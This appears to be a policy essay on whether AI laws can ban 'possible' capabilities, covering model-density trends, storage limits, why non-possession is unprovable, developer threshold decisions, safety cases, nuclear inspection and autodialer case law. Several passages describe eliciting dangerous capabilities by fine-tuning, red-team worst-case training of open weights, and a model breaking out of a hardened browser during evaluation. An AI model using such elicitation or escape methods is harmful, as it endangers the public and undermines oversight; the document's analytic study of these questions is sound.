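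Among 29 openly available base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In one of the paper's examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B, released the previous September. The later journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's news release *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

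If the smallest size for C halves at that rate, it would be 30 × 2^(−t/3.5) billion parameters after t months. That is 15 billion after three and a half months, 7.5 billion after seven, and about 2.8 billion after a year. It would reach 7 billion about ten days after the seven-month mark, so a 7-billion-parameter model that did not meet the standard in January would meet it by the middle of August, even if its owner had not changed it.

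Strictly, only the known minimum falls. If the law counts future training methods, the model already met the standard in January. If it counts only known methods, the model first meets the standard in August, because another company released a better small model. Neither seems a sensible way to treat the owner, who has no control over what other companies release.

The rate is somewhat uncertain. Xiao and colleagues measured it on five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and warn that it depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. No one has measured it for a dangerous capability. Small models may also have trained on material close to the tests, which would make them look more capable for their size than they are. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) repeats a common illustration of the trend, that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches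 a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If so, the required size halves every 11 months, about a third as fast as Xiao and colleagues measured. At that rate the line would take almost two years to reach 7 billion. The difference would probably not matter to a legislator planning for a decade.

The compute needed to learn C from scratch should fall too. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the 30-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 trillion tokens. If a 7.5-billion-parameter model could learn C from the same tokens, training it would take only 10^24 FLOP. After about 19 months of halving, the compute needed would drop below 10^23 FLOP, 1% of M's training compute. A law with a 1% limit covers M but not a blank network today, and by then it would cover both. This is a rough projection. Xiao and colleagues measured model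 size, not training compute, and a very small network may need more data to reach the same score, or may never reach it.

### How low the minimum could go

At least for facts, there is a minimum network size, because a network can't store more information than its parameters can hold. If C requires K bits of information that can't be worked out from anything else, and each parameter holds at most b bits, then N(C) is at least K / b. A single fact can take few bits. Li's example, the year an organisation was founded, takes about 9 bits if the year lies between 1500 and 2025.

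The value of b is harder to determine. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, b can be at most 16, but real networks store far less. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings of 704 bits each. The average across their models was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

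Allen-Zhu and Li got about 2 bits per parameter by training models on biographies and testing whether they could answer questions about them. Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 repetitions, the figure fell to 1 bit, and when useless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, capacity for the useful facts dropped by a factor of 20. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for one small family of transformers, and treats this as the amount those models stored, not as an upper limit for the design.

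Models trained on ordinary web text probably store far less useful information than the best of these figures suggest. This doesn't help their owners, because the widest standard depends on what the most favourable training could do. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is itself a lower bound on capacity because, as Morris and colleagues point out, training isn't guaranteed to find the best parameters. A better method might store more, so a minimum model size calculated from their figure could be too high.

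The floor is very loose in any case. Suppose C needs a million facts of 50 bits each, or 50 million bits. Storing them takes about 63 million parameters at 0.8 bits per parameter, 25 million at 2 bits, about 14 million at 3.6 bits, and roughly 3 million at the strict ceiling of 16 bits. Even 63 million is less than 1/400 of the 30-billion-parameter model in the example. For a much more demanding case, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. M is ten times the size of that model. It is hard to think of a dangerous capability that needs more facts than a model of M's size could hold.

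Still, the floor affects how quickly N(C) falls. Li argues that the density trend applies to procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, but not to arbitrary facts, which have to take up space. To check this, he tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. If the density of facts doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. They rose by about 1.6, which Li could not distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions that relies heavily on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

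Li's paper is a preprint with a single author. He also discarded questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which may make size look like a better predictor than it is. But the distinction is probably real, because models of a fixed size also show almost no improvement over time on SimpleQA, a factual test he did not write, though he had only ten models to compare on it.

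If so, a C made up mostly of obscure facts might still require about 30 billion parameters for years, and the 7-billion model would fall outside the standard for longer. But the capabilities that worry legislators usually combine facts with skill, and the number of parameters the skill requires can fall. Many of the facts need not be in the weights if the test for C allows the model a search engine or a few documents. M, with 70 billion parameters, would meet the standard even if C kept requiring 30 billion.

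### Capabilities that no model has shown

Every verdict so far has relied on a known model that does C. If the law instead forbids a capability X that no model has ever shown, such as designing a pathogen unlike any in nature, there is no 30-billion-parameter model to compare with M and no training run to repeat inside M. The smallest network that can do X might have 5 billion parameters or 50 trillion, and perhaps no network of this design could do X. The storage floor is of little use, because it is calculated from the facts a capability requires, and nobody knows which facts X requires. The objection from parity is strong here, since even if a network is large enough for X, there might be no feasible way to train it to do X.

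The claim that almost every large model qualifies holds for capabilities that some model of moderate size already has. For other capabilities, it is a conjecture, though past experience makes it a fairly good one over a few years. For example, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters might show X for the first time next year. If the smallest model size known to be enough for X then halved every 3.5 months, it would fall to M's size in about 16 months, or in a little over four years if it halved every 11 months.

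Before anyone has seen a model do the dangerous thing, nobody can say how large a model must be to do it. A regulator enforcing the ban on X today would have to pick a number of parameters or FLOP with no example to base it on. This is awkward for people who favor the widest standard because it applies so early.

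## Why non-possession cannot be proven

Under the widest standard, an owner who wants to keep a model has to prove non-possession, meaning that the model lacks the capability. For capability X, which no model has ever shown, the owner would have to show that no training by anyone, with any data and any amount of compute, could give the model X. The owner of the 7-billion-parameter model would have to show the same about C. No number of experiments can settle either claim.

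### The accusation and the denial

A team can prove that M is capable of C by fine-tuning M until it does C, but a failed attempt rules out only the procedure the team tried. Even a thousand failed attempts rule out at most a thousand procedures, and an untried one might still work.

Non-possession means that M will not do C, whatever training procedure anyone uses on it. A single success would refute this claim. Failures may make it more likely, but they cannot prove it, because there are always procedures that nobody has tried.

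Karl Popper, the 20th-century philosopher of science, made this asymmetry famous. He pointed out that a law of nature denies that something exists. For example, the conservation of energy implies that there are no perpetual motion machines. An inventor could refute the law by building one, but nobody can confirm it, because that would require searching every place at every time. A claim that something exists can be confirmed by finding an example, but no observation can show that it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist", which isn't refuted by failing to see a unicorn in one place, since someone could still see one elsewhere.

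Under the widest standard, the accusation that M has C is unfalsifiable. A single successful training run would falsify the owner's denial, but the owner can't confirm that denial, so nobody could ever prove in court that M lacks C.

M has a finite number of possible settings. If each of its 70 billion parameters takes 16 bits, there are 2^(1.12 × 10^12) of them, a number with about 337 billion digits. Checking every setting and finding that none did C would prove non-possession, but no conceivable computer could check them all.

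M almost certainly has C in the widest sense, so no honest evidence could prove that it doesn't. Being unable to prove non-possession mainly hurts owners whose models might lack the capability, such as the owner of the 7-billion-parameter model.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers give M, with its current parameters, 300 independent attempts at a task that would demonstrate C, and M fails every time. If M's chance of success on each attempt were p, it would fail all 300 with probability (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that M's success rate is below about 1%. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts (the "rule of three"), so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million failures in a row.

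A rate below 1% may still be dangerous. If the true rate were 0.5%, M would fail 300 times in a row about 22% of the time, and an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. This matters most when failure has no consequences and success is obvious. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of computer hacking is like this. An attacker with a copy of a program can attack it repeatedly and will know at once when an attack works. A live website that locks an account after a few wrong passwords allows far fewer attempts.

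Developers often make far fewer than 300 attempts per task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports safety tests of a model that can browse the web and run code, describes 16 attempts at each hacking exercise. Sixteen straight failures on one exercise would only show that the success rate is probably below 17%. OpenAI measured whether the model solved an exercise at least once in 12 attempts, which a model with a 17% success rate would do about 89% of the time. The average over more than 100 exercises is much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

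OpenAI also warns that its error margins can be too narrow when a model almost never succeeds. It calculates them by repeatedly drawing samples from the observed attempts. If all 16 attempts failed, every sample contains only failures, so the margin is zero.

The 300 failures also bound M's success rate only with its current parameters and the prompts, tools and time limits that the testers used. OpenAI's card includes a simulated attack on the computer network of a small online retailer, with 30 attempts in each of three set-ups. No model succeeded unaided or with a rough plan as a hint. When given partial code for the solution, all three models that OpenAI lists solved it with high accuracy. The code supplied some of the skill, so this result doesn't show that the models could do the task all along. But a tester who had run only the first set-up would have seen only failures.

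Sampling training procedures wouldn't solve this problem. If testers picked 300 fine-tuning recipes at random from a catalogue and all of them failed, they could conclude that probably fewer than 1% of the recipes in the catalogue work. But an attacker would look for the best recipe, which may be one that nobody had invented when the testers compiled the catalogue.

### Improvements that arrive after the test

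New methods regularly improve models that developers have already trained. One example in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training. Prompting a model to reason step by step required no additional training, and on many benchmarks it improved performance by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. A model that failed a test just before that technique became known could have passed it a month later with the same weights.

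These results are at least three years old, but the pattern has continued. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, applies the same unit to reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. It fits a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for models without reasoning training, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. By this estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match OpenAI's o1 on a test of hard science questions. Across the comparisons, the gain ranged from nothing to a hundredfold, with a central estimate of about tenfold, and the reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the compute.

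The estimate is rough because Epoch AI was partly guessing which older model each reasoning model came from, and because reasoning models also spend longer on each answer. That extra time accounted for about half the gain in the one case where Epoch AI could separate its effect. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and Epoch AI says it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark. An owner trying to prove non-possession would need to predict how much reasoning, and every later technique, would help with C.

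Small amounts of compute can also produce gains. Wei and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and no outside help. The attacker could let a hacking agent try more often or for longer, have it rewrite its own instructions or workflow, or fine-tune it on its own successful attempts. The agent's score on one set of exercises rose by more than 40% in relative terms. At the chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, eight hours is roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOP, around one three-thousandth of a 1% budget for Model M. The exercises came from a competition for high-school students, so the result shows that scores can rise with little compute but is weak evidence about serious attacks.

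Careful testers therefore treat their results as minimums. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three ways of connecting the same models to tools, reports that METR treats its published measurements as reasonable lower bounds. OpenAI uses the same term for its evaluations of ChatGPT agent. A lower bound helps an accuser because it shows that the model can do at least that much. To prove non-possession, the owner needs an upper bound, which ordinary tests don't provide.

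### What developers could not rule out

Companies have run into this difficulty under standards much narrower than merely possible capability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections*, an Anthropic announcement, explains that the company's policy required these safeguards both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. In effect, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold before it could forgo the stronger safeguards.

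Anthropic decided that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold at which a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it couldn't reach the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the new model did clearly better on some of the harmless tasks that testers use as stand-ins for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards while still evaluating whether it needed them, and noted that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold.

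OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, meaning that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no definitive evidence of this. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to this threshold and that a series of small improvements could push a model past it. Weeks later OpenAI gave almost the same explanation for one of the GPT-5 models. According to the forum post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, OpenAI had previously argued that its systems were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, and ChatGPT agent was the first case in which its argument depended on safeguards.

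A third case shows both halves of the asymmetry. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

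Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the Critical level. By then Astra had used two unknown flaws during a benchmark, built a working attack that broke out of a hardened web browser, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. These successes showed that Astra had reached that level. Another month of failed attempts might have made OpenAI less worried, but it couldn't have proved that Astra was below it.

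These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem. The thresholds contain words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully", so some of the uncertainty was probably about what the threshold meant. A company also benefits from being seen to take precautions. Developers sometimes do rule out a capability to their own satisfaction. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards above the one it received, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was far from the threshold.

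Still, ruling out capabilities seems to get harder as models improve. In a February 2026 entry on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. In an October 2024 entry, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the sixfold margin for further scaling in an earlier version of the policy, which is very little scaling compared with training that has no limit.

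### Negatives that arithmetic can prove

An owner can prove, without running a model, that it lacks a capability if the model is too small to store the facts the capability requires. Suppose C requires 50 million bits of facts, and the test for C allows no documents or web browser. A network with one million 16-bit parameters holds at most 16 million bits, so no training could give it C.

Popper held that a claim that something exists is irrefutable only when it stands alone, and that connecting it to a theory can make it testable. His example was element 72, hafnium, which chemists failed to find until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. A theory can narrow down where to look, and sometimes it can rule out every remaining place.

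The storage argument is a theory of this second kind, but it applies equally to every million-parameter network, regardless of its training data. The minimum size it establishes is also too small to help the owner of an ordinary-sized model.

Limits on information can also rule out a capability in a large model. Suppose C is reciting a secret key of 128 random bits. If M's training data and prompts never include the key or anything derived from it, M's chance of producing it on any attempt is 1 in 2^128, however much compute its owner uses. This is as good as a proof, but it depends on restricting the data. The widest standard has no such restriction, because "some training" includes training on the key. Most dangerous knowledge is also unlike a random key, because it can be derived from other knowledge. A weapon's design follows from physics and chemistry, so a capable enough model could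 in principle work it out.

### Inability arguments

Developers do not usually look for proofs of this kind to show that a model is safe. Some prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. A safety case for an AI model can use an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause serious harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes this as the main argument AI developers were then using.

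*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps for arguing that a model can't cause a catastrophe. A team of experts works out how people using the model, or the model itself, could cause one if there were no restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks that are easier to test and that any model able to carry out those plans could do. If the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, the developer concludes that it can't cause the catastrophe.

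The conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on several assumptions. The proxy tasks used to test the model must be necessary for the harm, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has. The experts who test it must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who will later use it. The model must also remain incapable as people modify it, for as long as it is in use.

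A good team can make each of these plausible for a "realistic deployment setting", which is the scope of the claim in *Safety Cases*. The last two can't be made plausible under the widest standard, because the model's future users would include anyone with any budget, and the modifications would include complete retraining. Understanding the model's inner workings may one day support inability arguments with less testing, but it wouldn't help here. It could show what M's current parameters do, but the standard concerns the parameters M might have after training.

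OpenAI did something close to this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's own researchers, acting as attackers, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used rewards and a web browser for biology, and practice exercises for hacking. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High capability level in both fields. According to the paper, this contributed to the decision to release the models.

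This is much better evidence than a failed prompt, and roughly what a regulator should want to see, but it can be challenged. Any error in the assessment of o3 would carry over to the comparison, and OpenAI had said only weeks earlier that its previous models were on the cusp of High in biology. The researchers were also testing their own employer's model, and other people can keep training the released weights with methods the team did not have.

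How much a failed search shows depends on the scope of the claim, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that some procedure using at most 10^23 FLOP would elicit C from a model, and that a strong team would find such a procedure nine times out of ten if it existed. If the team fails, the probability that one exists falls to about 4% (0.03 / 0.73). Now suppose the claim covers unlimited training, and the same team would find a working procedure only one time in a hundred. The same failure then lowers the probability only from 30% to 29.8%, so the same work provides almost no evidence on the legal question.

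Even a denial limited to a fixed amount of effort can't be proven by testing. There are about 10^3432 ways to choose 1,000 training examples from a pool of a million, and a team can try only a few of them. But a limit on effort lets testers match the resources of the people they worry about. Testers can even exceed them by using a version of the model that never refuses requests and several times the budget set in the law. If they still can't elicit the capability, the owner has a reasonable case for the denial, though choosing the limit raises its own problems.

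### What nuclear inspectors report

Nuclear inspectors have also worked for decades without being able to prove a negative. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not using nuclear material to make them, but it doesn't claim to have proven that a country has no secret programme. For countries that have accepted its wider inspection rules, it reports whether it has found any indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. If it hasn't, and all the declared material is accounted for, it concludes that the country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. For other countries, the conclusion covers only declared material.

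Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a weapons programme elsewhere. Governments responded by widening the inspection rules. This improved the search, but a finding of "no indication" still means only that inspectors looked in certain ways and found nothing.

AI inspectors could report in the same way if the law concerned something that exists, but the widest standard also covers capabilities that M would acquire only after training that nobody has carried out. A hidden enrichment plant uses electricity, employs people and leaves traces of uranium on its surfaces. The IAEA also works with fixed amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a rough measure of what a first bomb would need, so its inspectors know how much missing material to worry about. A capability that M has not yet acquired leaves no trace in M for an inspector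 to find. The nuclear equivalent would be to ask a country to show that it could never build a bomb, which no country with enough money, uranium and physicists could do.

### Who has to prove it

Courts routinely decide cases without certainty by using a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and a standard of proof, which determines how much evidence is enough. The manufacturer of a new medicine, for example, has to show that it is safe and effective for the proposed use, not for every dose and every patient, so clinical trials can provide the evidence. Laws on AI can assign the burden too. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above a compute threshold have high-impact capabilities, which puts them in its class of models with "systemic risk", but it lets their developers argue otherwise. An early draft of a California bill asked developers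 to reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities.

A law could still use non-possession, because a court could accept proof on the balance of probabilities. An inability argument might meet that standard if the claim includes a limit on effort. Without a limit, the result depends almost entirely on the size of the model, whichever side has the burden of proof.

| Model and capability | The state must prove possession | The owner must prove non-possession |
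|---|---|---|
| M, 70 billion parameters, capability C | State wins by pointing to the 30-billion-parameter model | Owner loses |
| 7 billion parameters, capability C | Owner wins until someone trains a model that small to do C | Owner loses |
| M, capability X, which no model has shown | Owner wins until some model of M's size or smaller shows X | Owner loses |
| 1 million parameters, a capability that needs 50 million bits | Owner wins | Owner wins by arithmetic |

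The state's evidence against M is another company's model, which would be equally strong evidence against an untrained network of M's size. In the second and third rows, the state could try to prove its case by training the accused model itself, but success would create what the law forbids. A lower standard of proof would not help the owner in the second row much. Small models keep gaining abilities that once needed large ones, so an honest expert would probably have to testify that a network of 7 billion parameters is more likely than not able to learn C eventually.

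Placing the burden on the owner can still be a deliberate choice. If a mistake could kill a great many people, it may be better to forbid some harmless models than to miss a dangerous one. Many safety rules work this way, including the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's rule exempted a model if further tests showed it was far enough below the threshold, as they had for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

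Without such a way out, nobody can meet the burden. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the UN Security Council required Iraq to account fully for its weapons programmes. In March of that year, the IAEA's director told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The American government did not consider this enough. The US-led Iraq Survey Group later found that the programme had ended in 1991. Iraq's long record of deception had given governments good reason to doubt it, so the case is not a pure example of an impossible demand. But it does show how rival states can treat a lack of evidence for a programme as a failure to prove that none exists. Under a treaty that banned merely possible capability, any party could raise the same objection about any large model at any time.

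## How a court and a missile agreement treated what a device could become

American judges have had to decide whether a law about what a telephone can do also covers what it could do after someone changes it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from autodialers, which it defines as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. With few exceptions, anyone who uses an autodialer to call or text a mobile phone without consent owes at least $500 per call or message. A court can triple that for a wilful violation, and there is no cap on the total.

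### The regulator's reading of "capacity"

Several companies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which interprets the Act, to confirm that "capacity" meant what the equipment could do at the time of the call, without further modification. The FCC refused in its 2015 *Declaratory Ruling and Order*, holding that a device's capacity includes its "potential functionalities", even if someone would have to add software to get them.

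The FCC had sensible reasons for rejecting a test of present ability. Since 2003 it had counted predictive dialers, which call centres use to time their calls, as autodialers, although the hardware cannot do this without separate software. It wanted to stop callers from evading the law by, for example, leaving the software uninstalled until they needed it. It feared that a test of present ability would cover little or no modern equipment. It also said that proof would be difficult, because a system with several functions may make many calls and an enforcer would have to show which function it used for each.

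The same ruling dealt with a beauty salon whose text messages went out through two companies. One company stored the customers' numbers and the other sent the messages, and each argued that its own equipment was not an autodialer. The FCC decided that the two systems could count as one autodialer if together they had the required capacity. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing a harmless model and, separately, a small file of parameter changes that gives the model capability C. Any sensible rule on capability would have to count the two together.

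A dissenting commissioner compared the FCC's reading to saying that a stadium with 80,000 seats has the capacity to hold 104,000 people. The FCC replied that adding seats takes construction work, whereas people can often modify dialing equipment remotely and cheaply. It accepted that there must be "more than a theoretical potential" for modification, and excluded rotary-dial phones, for example, because they would need such extreme changes.

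According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the rotary phone was the only dialing equipment that the FCC confirmed was outside the definition. The National Law Review's *FCC's Latest TCPA Ruling Opens Floodgates Even Wider* reports that Michael O'Rielly, another commissioner, thought it absurd that the agency had to use such an example. Smartphones were the obvious problem, because an app can make one dial random numbers. The FCC did not deny that its reading might cover them, but said it had no evidence of anyone suing individual consumers over typical smartphone use.

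### ACA International v. FCC

A group of businesses challenged the ruling, and on 16 March 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously set aside the FCC's explanation of which devices count as autodialers.

The businesses wanted the court to say that "capacity" means present ability, but the judges doubted that this would settle much. Suppose a phone autodials only after its owner presses a button. Even on the narrow reading, that phone has the capacity to autodial before anyone presses the button. Almost any reading of "capacity" therefore includes what a device could do after some further act.

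The judges set the labels aside and asked how much it takes to make the device an autodialer, which could range from flipping a switch to rebuilding the equipment from top to bottom. They also asked what kinds of equipment, and how much of it, the law would then cover.

Under the FCC's reading, the law would cover every smartphone, and nearly 80% of American adults owned one by the end of 2016. The court imagined a woman who gets a new acquaintance's number from a friend and texts him an invitation to a party. She would be breaking federal law, and if she invited ten people this way, she would owe at least $5,000. Congress passed the Act out of concern about some 30,000 telemarketing businesses and 300,000 solicitors, but the FCC had extended it to hundreds of millions of ordinary callers. The judges cited an earlier Supreme Court case that rejected a reading of "disability" covering some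 160 million people, because Congress had given the figure as 43 million.

In court the FCC retreated, arguing that its ruling had left the status of smartphones open. But it also argued that the Firefox web browser has the "capacity" to play Flash videos because a user can download a plug-in. The judges saw no relevant difference between a browser that needs a plug-in and a phone that needs an app, and neither resembled the rotary phone. So if the ruling covered smartphones, it was unreasonably broad, and if it did not, the FCC had not explained why it treated similar cases differently. The court also rejected the concern that a narrower reading would leave modern equipment uncovered. Congress need not have meant the term to apply to new equipment indefinitely, and the same Act has a rule about pagers, which have since fallen out of common use.

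The FCC lost because its interpretation covered too many devices, even though the change it relied on was tiny, since anyone can download an app in a minute. A ban on merely possible capability does badly on both the size of the change and the number of things covered. It counts changes as large as retraining the whole model, and it covers almost every large model, for the reasons already given.

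The court's distinction between a switch and a rebuild also fits AI models fairly well. If Model M does C as soon as its owner deletes an instruction to refuse, that is a switch. Fine-tuning M on 1,000 demonstrations is more like installing an app. Spending 4 × 10^24 FLOP, two-fifths of the compute used in M's original training, is much closer to rebuilding the equipment. The court didn't have to decide where the law should draw the line between these extremes, so its decision raises a useful question but sets no numerical threshold.

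### What the ruling depended on

The party invitation is a violation only because the FCC held that a call from a device with the capacity to autodial can break the law even if the caller does not use the autodialing features. O'Rielly thought that a person makes a call "using" an autodialer only by using the device as an autodialer. On his reading, the invitation would be lawful however broadly the FCC defined the equipment, and the dispute over "capacity" would matter far less. The court pointed this out but did not decide the question, because the businesses had not challenged the FCC's interpretation. It rejected the FCC's approach to capacity "at least given" that unchallenged interpretation.

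The judges were also interpreting one ambiguous word in an old statute, and they argued that Congress could not have meant to regulate nearly every phone in the country. If a legislature wrote that a model has a capability whenever any amount of training could produce it, a court could hardly reply that the legislature hadn't meant that. The result would also seem less absurd, because far fewer people have a 70-billion-parameter model than a phone. The case is good evidence of how judges react when an agency finds an unlimited standard in vague wording, but much weaker evidence that they would strike down a standard that a legislature had chosen openly.

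### What later courts decided about capacity

Three months later, in *King v. Time Warner Cable Inc* (2018), another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, had to decide what "capacity" means, not only whether the FCC's answer was reasonable. Araceli King had received 163 calls from the cable company about another customer's overdue bill. A lower court had awarded her triple damages for 153 of them, at $1,500 each or $229,500 in total, without determining whether the company's system could work as an autodialer when it made the calls.

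The Second Circuit held that "capacity" refers to a device's current functions, without any modification of its hardware or software. The caller need not have used those functions, and a feature that needs only the equivalent of a flipped switch counts as current. This test is narrower than the D.C. Circuit's, which asks how much change a device would need. Under *King*, a device that would need an additional feature falls outside the law, apparently even if the feature is free and installs in a minute. The judges still expected that courts might sometimes have to decide case by case how much is needed to activate a device's autodialing potential. They sent the question of whether Time Warner's system qualified back to the lower court.

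The court reasoned partly from ordinary speech. An employer looking for someone with the capacity to do certain engineering work will consider a qualified engineer who needs some instruction, but not a person who may get an engineering degree one day. This resembles the difference between eliciting a capability a model already has and training it to have a new one.

The Second Circuit also argued that legislators lose little by waiting, because a device with only a theoretical potential to autodial must gain the real ability before it can trouble anyone, and the law can apply then. This is persuasive for nuisance calls, where one call does little harm and the recipient can sue. It is less persuasive for help with a pathogen, because someone who holds M's weights could fine-tune them in private, and somebody might use C very soon after M gains it. People favour the widest standard mainly because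 they don't trust the law to act in time.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court took up the definition of an autodialer, but on a different point. Noah Duguid kept receiving security texts about a Facebook account, though he had never had one. The Court agreed to consider only whether an autodialer must be able to use a random or sequential number generator. It held that a device must have the capacity to use such a generator to store or produce phone numbers, and that Facebook's system was therefore not an autodialer.

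Law firms disagreed about what the ruling meant for "capacity". Wyrick Robbins' *CUL8R TCPA* reported that the Court had not addressed the word's meaning, while Morrison Foerster's *Much-Anticipated Supreme Court Ruling Limits the TCPA's Definition of an Autodialer* said that the Court had stressed use over mere capacity. The opinion supports both readings, since it requires in one place that the equipment "must use" a generator, but its formal holding concerns the capacity to use one. Wyrick Robbins' reading is probably safer, because neither side was arguing about present and potential ability. A smartphone can acquire a number generator from an app, so the question that the D.C. Circuit faced could in principle arise again under the Supreme Court's definition.

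The justices shared the D.C. Circuit's worry about breadth. Duguid's reading would have made virtually every modern mobile phone an autodialer, and the Court said this would take a chainsaw to a problem that Congress had meant to treat with a scalpel. Duguid replied that ordinary phones need a person to operate them. The Court answered that all devices need some human intervention, and it declined to read the Act as requiring judges to decide how much automation is too much. Judges may be similarly reluctant to decide how much fine-tuning is too much, which is a reason for a legislature to set a numerical limit.

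### A missile rule based on possible performance

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among governments that limits exports of missiles and the technology for making them. Both the MTCR and the FCC's ruling apply to what a device could do, whether or not anyone has made the device do it, but only the MTCR gives clear answers for most devices.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest category covers any complete rocket system "capable of" carrying at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. This includes space launchers and the sounding rockets that scientists use to study the upper atmosphere. According to the *MTCR Handbook*, governments should apply a strong presumption of denial to any request to export such a system. Rockets that reach 300 km with a smaller payload fall into a less strict category.

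The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines "capable of" as suitable for a purpose, even if nobody has configured or modified the item for it. It defines range as the maximum distance that the system's design allows when fully loaded with fuel, on the trajectory that gives the greatest range, in a standard atmosphere with no wind. Operational restrictions and limits imposed by data links do not affect this figure. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the rule by promising to fly a rocket only 250 km, or by programming it to stop there.

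Governments must also take account of the ability to trade range for payload, because a rocket with a lighter load flies further. For example, a single-stage rocket with 1,500 kg of structure, 2,500 kg of propellant and a 1,000 kg payload would have a mass of 5,000 kg at launch and 2,500 kg once the propellant is gone. Its final speed is roughly its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of those masses. If the exhaust speed is 2,300 metres per second, the final speed is 2,300 × ln 2, or about 1,594 metres per second. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, the rocket's greatest range is the square of that speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, or about 259 km.

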